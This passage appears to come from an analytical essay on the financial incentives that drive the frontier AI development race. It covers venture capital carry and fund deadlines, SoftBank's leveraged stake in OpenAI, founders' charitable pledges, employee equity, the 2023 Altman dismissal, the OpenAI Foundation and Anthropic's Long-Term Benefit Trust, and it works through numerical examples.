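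In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the waiver request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

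Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, but many would welcome guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to unnamed experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common answer was that existing law can handle legitimate cooperation, perhaps with help from business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One respondent pointed to a "long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation in advance, saying the developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to avoid the risks. The Chamber is a business lobby and published selected answers without a count, so its report is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

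Cooperation on safety methods is easier to defend than an agreement on development speed. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several lawful ways to work together on safety. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up.

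### Equity swaps between developers

Developers could also own shares in one another. This idea usually appears in lists of deals that might reduce racing, with no terms or prices given. Lawfare has published a broader argument that developers should collaborate because "mutual interdependence" would reduce hostility between them.

Suppose each of two developers owned a fraction *x* of the other, and their own businesses earned *π*₁ and *π*₂. The outside shareholders of the first would receive

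(*π*₁ + *xπ*₂)/(1 + *x*).

They would value a dollar earned by the rival *x* times as much as a dollar earned by their own company, so their enmity would be 1 − *x*. In the race example, a 10 percent swap would lower the chance of disaster they would accept from 16.7 to 15 percent, and a 25 percent swap would lower it to 12.5 percent, so only a very large swap would change much.

Cross-ownership between developers has an advantage over common ownership by outside investors, because it changes the incentives of founders who control their companies without an investor having to persuade them. If OpenAI and Anthropic each owned part of the other, Anthropic's co-founders would become richer when OpenAI succeeded, regardless of the shares' voting rights.

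The same swap would also give both developers a reason to charge higher prices, and a regulator could challenge it under the Clayton Act. A contract that paid out only if one developer's value passed, say, $10 trillion would affect everyday competition less, while still making the two compete less intensely for the largest prize. The contract would not bind a third developer, which could take advantage of the other two's caution to overtake them.

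Even a full merger of two rival developers would end only the race between them, and it would give their owners no new reason to care about losses outside AI.

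## Venture capital: option-like payoffs and funds that must end

An ordinary shareholder gains and loses in proportion to their stake, but the manager of a venture fund usually takes a share of the fund's profits and none of its losses. This payoff is convex, meaning it rises steeply with success and falls little with failure, so the manager can profit from a gamble that loses the fund money on average.

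### How a fund pays its manager

Outside investors, called limited partners, supply nearly all of a venture fund's money, but the manager chooses the companies, negotiates the terms and casts the votes. According to Broughman and Wansley's *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), the manager typically receives an annual fee of 2 percent of the committed money, plus 20 percent of the fund's profits, known as "carried interest" or carry. The fee on a $1 billion fund is $20 million a year, however the investments turn out.

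Suppose the manager of such a fund can take a certain return of 1.5 times its money, or a 10 percent chance of 12 times with a 90 percent chance of losing everything. Leaving out the fee, the average results are:

| | Certain 1.5 times | 10% chance of 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fund | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Manager's carry | $100 million | $220 million |
| Limited partners | $1.4 billion | $980 million |

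The gamble more than doubles the manager's expected carry, but on average it returns less to the limited partners than they put in. The manager would prefer the gamble at any chance of success above 4.5 percent, even though the fund would be worth only $545 million on average at that threshold. The limited partners would want a chance of at least 14.3 percent.

Real managers are probably more careful than this, since most hope to raise another fund. If losing everything cost the manager $200 million in fees from the next fund, a manager who took the gamble would give up an expected $180 million in fees to gain $120 million in carry.

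In the example, the manager also stakes the whole fund on one bet. If the manager instead split the money equally among 20 companies, each with an independent 10 percent chance of returning 12 times the amount invested, the expected carry would be about $86 million, less than the certain $100 million. Gains on the winners must cover losses on the other companies before the manager takes a share. Carry therefore rewards risk most when one company makes up most of a fund, or when the fund's companies succeed and fail together, as AI startups might.

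### Why managers look for a few enormous successes

Broughman and Wansley cite data from one large limited partner in which about 6 percent of investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. Suppose a fund invests $20 million in each of 50 companies and turns that $1 billion into $3 billion. With those proportions, three companies would bring in $1.8 billion, 30 times what they cost. The other 47 would bring in $1.2 billion, 28 percent more than they cost. In the same data, the most successful funds had more money-losing investments than other funds.

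A manager can therefore prefer that each company pursue a small chance of enormous success rather than a good chance of modest success. Founders may resist, because they can't spread their risk across 50 companies. Broughman and Wansley argue that the two sides strike an unspoken bargain in which the founder accepts the riskier strategy and the investors offer job security, a chance to sell some shares early, and help finding a new job if the company fails.

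The strategies they describe include releasing unfinished products, neglecting legal compliance, and selling an illegal product in the hope that its popularity will change the law. Releasing unfinished products is close to racing. People outside the bargain bear part of the risk without compensation.

An older theory gives venture capitalists almost the opposite role. Under this theory, founders' shares, which resemble options, could also encourage too much risk, but investors on the board would hold the founders back. Investors now seem less able to do so. After the first major funding round, venture capitalists controlled the boards of 37.3 percent of startups in 2002 and 10.1 percent in 2017.

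That decline may simply reflect investors giving up control to win deals, so it doesn't show that they want more risk. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition is part of the explanation. They support their theory with a formal model and cases such as Uber and WeWork, which are better evidence that the pressure exists than of how strong it is.

A lawsuit over Good Technology, a software company, is the most direct example of how carry can affect directors' decisions. The company's common shareholders alleged that directors from venture firms refused a stock market listing because it would not have earned them carry. The directors held out for a more profitable deal, which never came.

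Venture investors usually buy preferred shares with a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back in a sale before common shareholders receive anything. Suppose a fund has paid $100 million for 20 percent of a startup. The startup can accept an offer of $120 million, or carry on with a 30 percent chance of a sale at $400 million and a 70 percent chance of ending up worthless. Both choices have an expected value of $120 million. The fund would get $100 million from accepting the offer and an expected $30 million from carrying on. The founders and employees would get $20 million from accepting and an expected $90 million from carrying on.

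In a struggling company, a liquidation preference gives the fund a reason to be cautious and the founders a reason to gamble. It matters much less in a very successful company, where the fund makes more by converting its preferred shares to common stock.

Private companies can also hide misconduct more easily. *Taming Unicorns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a summary of Wansley's earlier work, concerns startups worth more than $1 billion. One of them, Theranos, had to void or correct nearly a million blood tests. When a company's shares rarely trade, short sellers and analysts have little to gain from exposing its misconduct. This secrecy is a separate problem from carry, but it makes a dangerous shortcut more profitable, because the next buyer of the shares may not know about the shortcut.

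### Deadlines

Most venture funds last about ten years, and the manager is supposed to sell the investments and return the money by then. A manager near the deadline may sell a company too early, or press it to do something that raises its price quickly.

Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of a developer's shares. Skipping a safety test would raise their value by 10 percent but create a 4 percent chance, in each of the next five years, of an accident that makes them worthless. An investor who keeps the shares for five years would expect to lose about $103 million. A fund that sells after one year would expect to gain $56 million, as long as the buyer doesn't know about the skipped test. The difference comes entirely from selling before most of the danger has passed, not from carry.

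The best evidence that deadlines change funds' decisions comes from which companies they choose. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) studied 3,435 funds between 1980 and 2010. Compared with funds in their first three years, older funds picked companies that were on average 3.5 years older and had raised half a funding round more. Funds without a fixed end, including those run by corporations, did not show this pattern, so the deadline is a likely cause.

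The older funds in Barrot's study looked for companies they could sell soon, which is different from pressing a company to hurry. In the journal version of *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (2017), companies backed by funds with more time left also had larger increases in patents. These funds may have helped the companies innovate, or may only have chosen them at an age when patent counts grow quickly. Barrot also found that deadlines mattered less after technology stocks did unusually well, so deadlines may have only a weak effect in an AI boom.

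In *VC funds*, Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea model a fund whose manager privately learns, midway through a project, how good it is and how long it will take to sell. Because the limited partners know neither, the manager makes two kinds of mistake: continuing bad projects and neglecting good ones that will not be ready before the fund ends. A careful developer that needed an extra two years could be neglected in this way. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandel and colleagues found that giving the manager a financial claim on unfinished projects reduces this neglect.

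Studies disagree about how the deadline affects success. Barrot found that experienced investors were slightly more likely to sell a company successfully if they had bought it late in a fund's life. *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, by Montag, Haran Rosen and colleagues, found more successes among companies backed early in a fund's life and attributes this to more follow-on money, closer monitoring and better entrepreneurs. Both studies define success as a profitable exit, which does not measure whether the company endangered anyone.

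The ten-year limit has also become less strict. According to Legal Talk Network's *We Need to Rein in Silicon Valley Unicorns Says Law Prof* (2026), most startups used to go public within four to seven years. That left a fund time to sell, but many startups now stay private for much longer. Loizos (2025) reports in *‘Our funds are 20 years old’* that funds last nearly twice as long as they once did.

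A startup probably faces a more pressing deadline, which is when its own money runs out. Investors usually provide enough for 12 to 24 months and agree with the company on milestones to reach before the next round. A developer that must show progress every year or two has a reason to hurry even if its investors' funds have a decade left.

### Why pension funds don't restrain the managers they hire

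Many limited partners are pension funds and university endowments, and the portfolio argument depends on these same institutions opposing reckless development. They supply the money for venture investments, so one might expect them to restrain the managers to protect their wider interests.

The earlier example of a risky step, which adds $50 billion to a developer's value and costs other companies $200 billion, shows why they don't. Suppose a pension fund owns 0.1 percent of all other companies and supplied a tenth of the money in a venture fund that owns 2 percent of the developer. The venture fund is already profitable, so its manager keeps 20 percent of any further gain. The step adds $1 billion to the value of the venture fund's stake. The manager receives $200 million of this and, with $50 million in index funds, loses about $100,000. The pension fund receives $80 million but loses $200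 million on its other holdings.

The pension fund should oppose the step and the manager should support it, but the manager controls the vote. Limited partners give up control of individual investments in return for limited liability, and they commit their money before they know which companies it will go to. A pension fund that dislikes a deal can refuse to join the manager's next fund, but by then the developer has already spent the money. By refusing, the pension fund might also lose its place in a successful fund, while every diversified investor would share the benefit of a safer developer.

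Diversification may even make limited partners more tolerant of risk. Broughman and Wansley point out that venture funds are usually a small part of an institution's assets, so the institution can accept many failed companies in return for one enormous success. That is sensible when a failure hurts only the company's investors, but not when it damages the rest of the institution's portfolio. The staff who choose venture funds may not be responsible for that portfolio, however.

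Limited partners have the most power before they commit their money. Under Alex Friedman's proposed compact, institutions would use that power by hiring only managers who meet standards for AI oversight. Enough institutions would have to join that a manager couldn't easily raise the money elsewhere.

### Venture funds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Bessemer together held 5.5 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares, worth about $60 billion at the offering price. If all of it is Class A stock, they have about 4 percent of the general vote, compared with the Founder LLC's 50.1 percent.

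Success has also made their managers' payoffs less like options. Suppose a fund paid $1 billion for a stake now worth $20 billion and has no other investments. Its manager's carry is $3.8 billion. A bet with equal chances of doubling the stake or losing it would raise the expected carry to only $3.9 billion, and few people would risk $3.8 billion for that. If the stake were still worth the $1 billion it cost, the same bet would raise the expected carry from zero to $100 million.

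A manager with large profits to protect therefore has a reason to avoid risks that could ruin the developer, but not risks that would harm only other people.

Venture funds without votes could still have influence if a developer needed their money, but they have supplied little of OpenAI's recent funding. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided about $110 billion of the latest $122 billion round, or 90 percent, according to 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Information. Amazon had completed its whole $50 billion investment, including $35 billion that had been conditional, according to the same report. The round's other investors, many of them not venture funds, together bought about 1.4 percent of OpenAI.

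Financial investors were more important to Anthropic, where Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia helped lead the May round. They might have had some influence on Anthropic's pace if they had invested only on condition that it move faster or more carefully. Anthropic has since gained access to the public stock market and depends on them less.

### SoftBank's concentrated bet

SoftBank is OpenAI's largest financial backer. Unlike a venture fund, it is a listed company with no date by which it must close. It also borrows heavily, and its stake in OpenAI makes up a large part of what it owns.

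Singh (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that SoftBank valued its stake in OpenAI at $99.6 billion at the end of September. That was $45 billion more than it had paid so far, with the last $10 billion of its $64.6 billion investment still due. The credit rating agency S&P estimated that OpenAI would make up about 30 percent of SoftBank's portfolio after the latest investment, according to 赵's *单日大跌超10%，软银重押OpenAI的代价开始显现？*, which relays CNBC's reporting.

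These figures give a rough idea of how much harm to other companies SoftBank would tolerate. If its $110 billion stake is 30 percent of its portfolio, the rest is worth about $256 billion. That is 0.26 percent of the value of all other companies, assuming they are worth $100 trillion. SoftBank would then gain $6.5 billion on its stake from the risky step and lose about $0.5 billion on its other holdings. It should object only if the step cost other companies more than about $2.5 trillion. The threshold was $50 billion for the index fund in the earlier example and $12.5 trillion for the founder who had sold half their shares.

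The estimate assumes that SoftBank's other holdings would suffer like the average company's. But Arm, the chip designer, makes up about as much of the portfolio as OpenAI does, and it also profits when companies spend more on AI.

SoftBank paid for much of the stake with debt. In March it arranged a $40 billion loan, due by March 25, 2027, to fund its latest investment and for other purposes, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It has since replaced some of its short-term debt with other loans, including $11.9 billion from around 20 banks, which Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) says it must repay in two years.

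A further $10 billion loan to SoftBank depends directly on OpenAI's value. 金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026) describes OpenAI shares as the collateral, while Singh explains that SoftBank did not formally pledge them. Both report that if the shares fall far enough, SoftBank may have to provide more cash or repay the loan early. A setback at OpenAI could therefore force SoftBank to pay out cash within weeks, even if OpenAI later recovered.

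In the three months to September, SoftBank's financing costs more than doubled to ¥462 billion (about $3 billion), according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. SoftBank is relying on its investments to gain more than it pays in interest.

Debt magnifies both gains and losses. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out the company's policy of keeping net debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings in normal times and never above 35 percent. If net debt were at 25 percent and OpenAI became worthless, debt would rise to nearly 36 percent of the remaining holdings, and SoftBank's shareholders would lose 40 percent of their net assets. If OpenAI doubled in value instead, they would gain 40 percent. Their payoff would become convex only if losses were so large that lenders bore some of them.

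Observers disagree about how close that danger is. Finance professor Jay Ritter told CNBC that buying SoftBank is to some extent a leveraged bet on OpenAI. Comgest portfolio manager Richard Kaye replied that SoftBank owns enough other shares to cover its debts, so a disappointment at OpenAI need not cause a cash crisis. S&P cut its outlook on SoftBank's credit to negative in March but returned it to stable in July, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). If Kaye is right, SoftBank has little reason to gamble for survival and would lose a lot if an accident ruined OpenAI.

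Even if SoftBank is solvent, it has reasons to want OpenAI to grow quickly. A higher OpenAI valuation makes it easier for SoftBank to borrow, and a stock market listing would let it sell shares to repay loans. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy also plans to build an eight-gigawatt data center complex in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. A long pause in development could hurt the value of SoftBank's shares, its ability to borrow and its rental income at the same time.

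SoftBank cannot appoint any of OpenAI's directors, so its influence comes from money it has not yet provided. It had that influence before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because part of its investment depended on the restructuring. By October 2026, SoftBank had paid its latest commitment in full. It would regain some influence if OpenAI needed more money from it.

### How much venture capital can explain

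Ending carried interest would probably do little to slow Anthropic or OpenAI. Venture funds have few votes at either company, and the fund managers with the largest gains no longer have much to gain from a long-shot bet. Founders or a foundation would still be in charge, strategic investors would still supply much of the money, and the developers would still compete for the same rewards.

Venture capital may explain more about how the race began. Venture funds, which look for a few enormous successes, helped finance AI developers before they could raise tens of billions of dollars elsewhere, and competition among investors helped founders keep control. These pressures still apply to young developers that depend on venture funds for their next round, and a developer that is far behind has the most to gain from a long shot.

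## Founders, employees and the OpenAI Foundation

The investors described so far invested in a developer mainly for profit. Founders, employees and the OpenAI Foundation also gain financially when a developer succeeds, but they say its success matters to them for other reasons. Those reasons can favor restraint, but even someone who doesn't care about the money can see them as grounds for racing.

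### The Anthropic co-founders' pledges

At the offering price, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about $20 billion of its stock. They have pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave each with about $4 billion and send about $112 billion to charity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that the filing named all seven as selling stockholders. But all existing holders together sold only about $2 billion of stock in the offering, so the co-founders sold at most 1.5 percent of theirs.

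Whether a pledge removes the incentive to race depends partly on when the shares change hands. A charity that receives shares and sells them today gains nothing if the price later rises, but if the founder keeps the shares for ten years first, a doubling of the price doubles the gift. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants. The gift reduced his wealth, but Lichtenberg notes that he still votes those shares under proxy agreements.

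Planning to give money away can also make a founder more willing to gamble. A second $20 billion would hardly change a billionaire's life, so someone who wanted the money for themselves would not risk the first $20 billion to get it. But a charity that buys vaccines can help roughly twice as many people with twice the money, so a donor might consider an even chance of $40 billion or nothing about as good as a certain $20 billion.

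On the other hand, a donor who cares about strangers should count harm to strangers, which the formula *sG* − *mL* leaves out. The risky step described earlier adds $50 billion to a developer's value and costs other companies $200 billion, for a net loss of $150 billion. A co-founder with 1.8 percent of the developer gains $900 million, of which $720 million goes to charity. The step would make sense to this donor only if a dollar given to charity did about 210 times as much good as a dollar in an ordinary shareholder's account. If all seven co-founders treated their pledged shares as a single fund, the figure would be about 30.

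Some donors believe in multiples that large. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, which makes it worth 100 times as much to someone living on $600 a year as to someone living on $60,000. That reasoning could justify the step for the joint fund, but not for one co-founder's pledge. However, the comparison assumes that only shareholders bear the losses, and a pandemic or a long blackout would also hurt the people the charity was trying to help.

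The pledges make greed a weaker explanation for the co-founders' choices. But the co-founders still have a reason to want a higher share price, since the causes they support will get more money if Anthropic is worth more.

### Why a careful developer might race

A person can race to develop frontier AI without owning shares in a developer. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, yet he has competed willingly.

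*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its governance, gives two reasons why a company worried about AI should build it. The first is that effective safety research depends on having frontier models to study, and commercial success helps pay for those models. The second is that Anthropic wants to foster a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer, and says it can do so only as a viable company. Another reason is who would be ahead otherwise. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, mentions Anthropic's long-standing concern about AI falling into authoritarian or nefarious hands.

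Suppose two developers are racing and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. The careful one's AI would have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and its rival's a 20 percent chance. The overall risk is 12.5 percent. If the careful developer cut some safety work, its own risk would rise to 7 percent, but its chance of winning would rise to 60 percent. The overall risk would then fall to 12.2 percent. With the same 60 percent chance of winning, the overall risk would exceed the original 12.5 percent only if the careful developer's own risk rose above 7.5 percent.

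This argument does not depend on money, so a founder who gave away all their shares could still accept it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, anyone who thinks a rival would misuse powerful AI has high enmity toward that rival, even if their reasons are unselfish.

However, every developer can believe it is the careful one. If both developers in the example are equally careful but each thinks the other is reckless, both will cut safety. Neither becomes more likely to win, and the risk of disaster rises from 5 to 7 percent. Founders are also poor judges of the question because they gain wealth and importance if they reach the answer that lets them continue.

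A lead in AI development improves safety only if the leading developer eventually uses it to be careful. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company would accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but would not slow down alone. If so, its lead would improve safety less than the argument for leading implies. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, so investors may have bought shares in a more cautious company than the filing describes.

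### How employees are paid

Young companies pay employees partly in stock. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's estimated value when the employee received the option. On November 27, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them the same day for about $90 to $92 each, according to the SEC's *Form 4* (2026), on which company insiders report their trades. He made about $74 million before tax and kept another 11 million options with the same purchase price, worth nearly $1 billion.

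Like a venture manager's carry, an option rewards gambling most when its holder has little profit to lose. An employee with a new option to buy at the current price of $90 gains $90 if the price doubles and need not buy if it halves. Rao's remaining options would lose about half their value if the price halved. Long-serving staff can therefore have more to lose from a failed gamble than new colleagues paid in options.

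Until a company goes public, its employees cannot sell their shares on an exchange. The company may instead arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares at an agreed price. The company decides when to hold the offer and who can take part. Employees can hold shares worth millions but have little cash until the sale closes, which gives them a reason to dislike anything that might disrupt the sale.

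Equity can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Kokotajlo's refusal is evidence that some employees will give up a fortune on principle, but few employees faced such a direct choice, and even fewer refused to sign.

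### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In autumn 2023, the venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of OpenAI employees' stakes. The price valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year.

On November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. The share sale was now in doubt, and investors pressed for Altman's return. On November 20, Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

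More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had taken part in the dismissal three days earlier, signed it. On November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The share sale went ahead a few months later.

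Employees had a strong financial reason to sign the letter. An employee hoping to sell $2 million of equity could have lost the whole sale if OpenAI fell apart. Microsoft offered to match their pay, but it was unclear whether this would replace their stakes in OpenAI. Those stakes might have become nearly worthless if the employees had carried out their threat to leave, so the letter protected their wealth only if the board gave in.

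Over 90 percent of employees signed, probably not for money alone, since recent hires had earned little equity. Many employees admired Altman, and the board never gave them a specific example of what he had done wrong. The letter's signers also accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Signing became easier as the list grew, because employees did not want to be left at an empty company. Separating these motives would require comparing the holdings of signers and non-signers, and no such comparison is public.

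A law firm's review for the new board attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the crisis was not a clear case of employees overruling a safety decision. The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last, because employees could leave and investors could take their money elsewhere, even though neither group had a vote.

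Employees could use the same power to demand more caution. They would have to act together, and their demands would carry more weight if those who left didn't do the same work for a rival. Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI together, partly over disagreements about safety, and started another frontier developer.

### The OpenAI Foundation's double role

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors who are supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission, and nearly all of its wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. At the end of 2025, it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. A 1 percent rise in the value of its equity would add about 34 times that amount to its assets.

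The OpenAI Foundation was very small until recently. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024, the annual return that American charities file with the IRS, lists one employee, $4,433 in contributions and nine voting directors, eight of whom counted as independent.

The foundation owns about 22.6 percent of OpenAI, so it would gain $11.3 billion from the risky step in the earlier example. Like the co-founders, it could tell itself that the money would do more good in its hands. But because its stake is much larger, each dollar it gave away would need to do only about 14 times as much good as an ordinary dollar to make up for the losses, compared with 210 times for a single co-founder. A charity that owns a large part of a dangerous company can therefore find it easier to excuse the danger than a donor who owns a small part.

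According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the foundation also has rights to more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone. They add to this incentive. The rights pay nothing if the share price rises only ninefold, so they give the foundation a convex payoff on top of its ordinary shares.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, which preceded the recapitalization, provide some protection. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model. These rules address the conflict directly, but the people applying them still know how delaying a release would affect the foundation's assets.

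Many of the foundation's directors also have duties to the company. When the recapitalization took effect, all but one of them also sat on the company's board. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, campaigned to preserve OpenAI's charitable assets for the public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation's governance has alarmed its critics most. Independent directors would find it easier to refuse a release because they would not have already discussed it as directors of the company.

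Tax law could have forced the foundation to diversify. American private foundations generally must spend about 5 percent of their investment assets each year and can own only a limited share of any one business. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which is exempt from those rules. If a 5 percent requirement applied to all its OpenAI holdings, it would have to spend more than $8 billion a year, about 200 times its grants in 2025. It would probably have to sell shares to do so, which would make its finances depend a little less on OpenAI every year.

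### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids the OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest because its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic put its charitable stake in the separate Public Benefit Fund, so the trust that can choose directors does not hold the stake that would gain value if those directors raced to develop AI.

The Trust's power over Anthropic's board has increased. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Since February 2026 they have had the right to elect four of seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals.

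The Trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, but a vacancy can leave it without one. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong user loops (2026) listed the directors as of early October and found one of the Trust's four seats vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so the Trust's side would have lost if the directors had split along those lines.

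Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. The powers Anthropic described in 2023 were less direct. The Trust had a right to advance notice of certain major actions, and it could elect and remove directors, who could then stop a decision. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure leaders tested future models for catastrophic dangers and did not put being first to market above everything else.

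The Trust's original five trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from that group. The other three current trustees are a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist, according to Lichtenberg. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Experienced outsiders may be better at standing up to a chief executive than at judging whether a particular model is dangerous, though they could hire safety advisers.

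Mowshowitz believes that founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If so, that power probably comes from the original design, which let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to increase as the Trust's power grew. Anthropic justified the override by calling the Trust an experiment that might need correcting.

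loops found no such override in the charter that applied before the listing and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. According to Anthropic, employees' Class E shares can vote on only a few matters. These probably include changes to the Trust. The founders have only about 60 percent of the general vote, so a supermajority rule could require them to win over the employees as well.

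If that is how the override works, large Anthropic shareholders can overrule trustees who own no stock, and they would have the most reason to do so when the Trust was blocking something profitable. Yet OpenAI's staff forced out a board without any formal right to do so, and nearly destroyed the company in the process. With a supermajority rule, the trustees at least know how much opposition they can survive.

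### Protection from investors and from correction

Anthropic's founders sought extra votes partly to insulate themselves from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. This can protect safety work. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on safety research that brings in no revenue, and investors value the company at 20 times its profits. Ending the research would raise the company's value by about $40 billion, leaving aside taxes and any accidents the research would have prevented. A fund with 1 percent of the shares in an ordinary company could make $400 million by persuading other shareholders to replace the directors with ones who would end it, but at Anthropic the founders' extra votes would defeat the attempt.

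Popular AI (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders' voting control could shield long-term research from demands for faster returns, but that it concentrates authority over safety in a small group. The same votes would protect the founders if they cut the research themselves. Investors who held the whole market and feared an accident would be as powerless as investors who wanted a quick profit.

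Shareholders' one other remedy is to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. In a listed public benefit corporation, Delaware law gives this right to holders of at least $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. However, judges generally defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and people who own no shares cannot bring such a case.

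Replacing the founders with the Trust would not make the company much easier to correct. KSL reports that the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' special share lapses. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have abandoned it because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. It could keep a reckless buyer from taking control of Anthropic, but shareholders would also have to wait longer to remove a director who acted recklessly.

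While the founders remain, the trustees are the only people outside the company who can replace most of its board. They would need to learn about a problem in time, agree among themselves and choose directors willing to overrule the chief executive. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic's employees, whose wealth depends on the company, would accept the result.

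## Cloud and chip companies that are both investors and suppliers

Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, and Microsoft appoints no directors at OpenAI, but all three do business with the developers they partly own. A strategic investor's return has four parts: the value of its shares, its profit on the computing power it sells to the developer, the fees it keeps for reselling the developer's models, and the investment's effect on its own AI products.

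| Part of the return | Example | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Amazon's stake in Anthropic | The success of that developer |
| Computing profit | Google renting chips to Anthropic | Spending by every developer the supplier serves |
| Resale fees | Microsoft selling Claude to its cloud customers | Sales of every model the cloud company offers |
| Own AI products | Google's Gemini, Amazon's Nova | Better models to build on, or weaker rivals |

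A supplier that serves several developers can earn more computing profit and resale fees when the race between them intensifies, whoever wins. Computing sales depend especially on the race, because developers use so much computing to build their next models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers.

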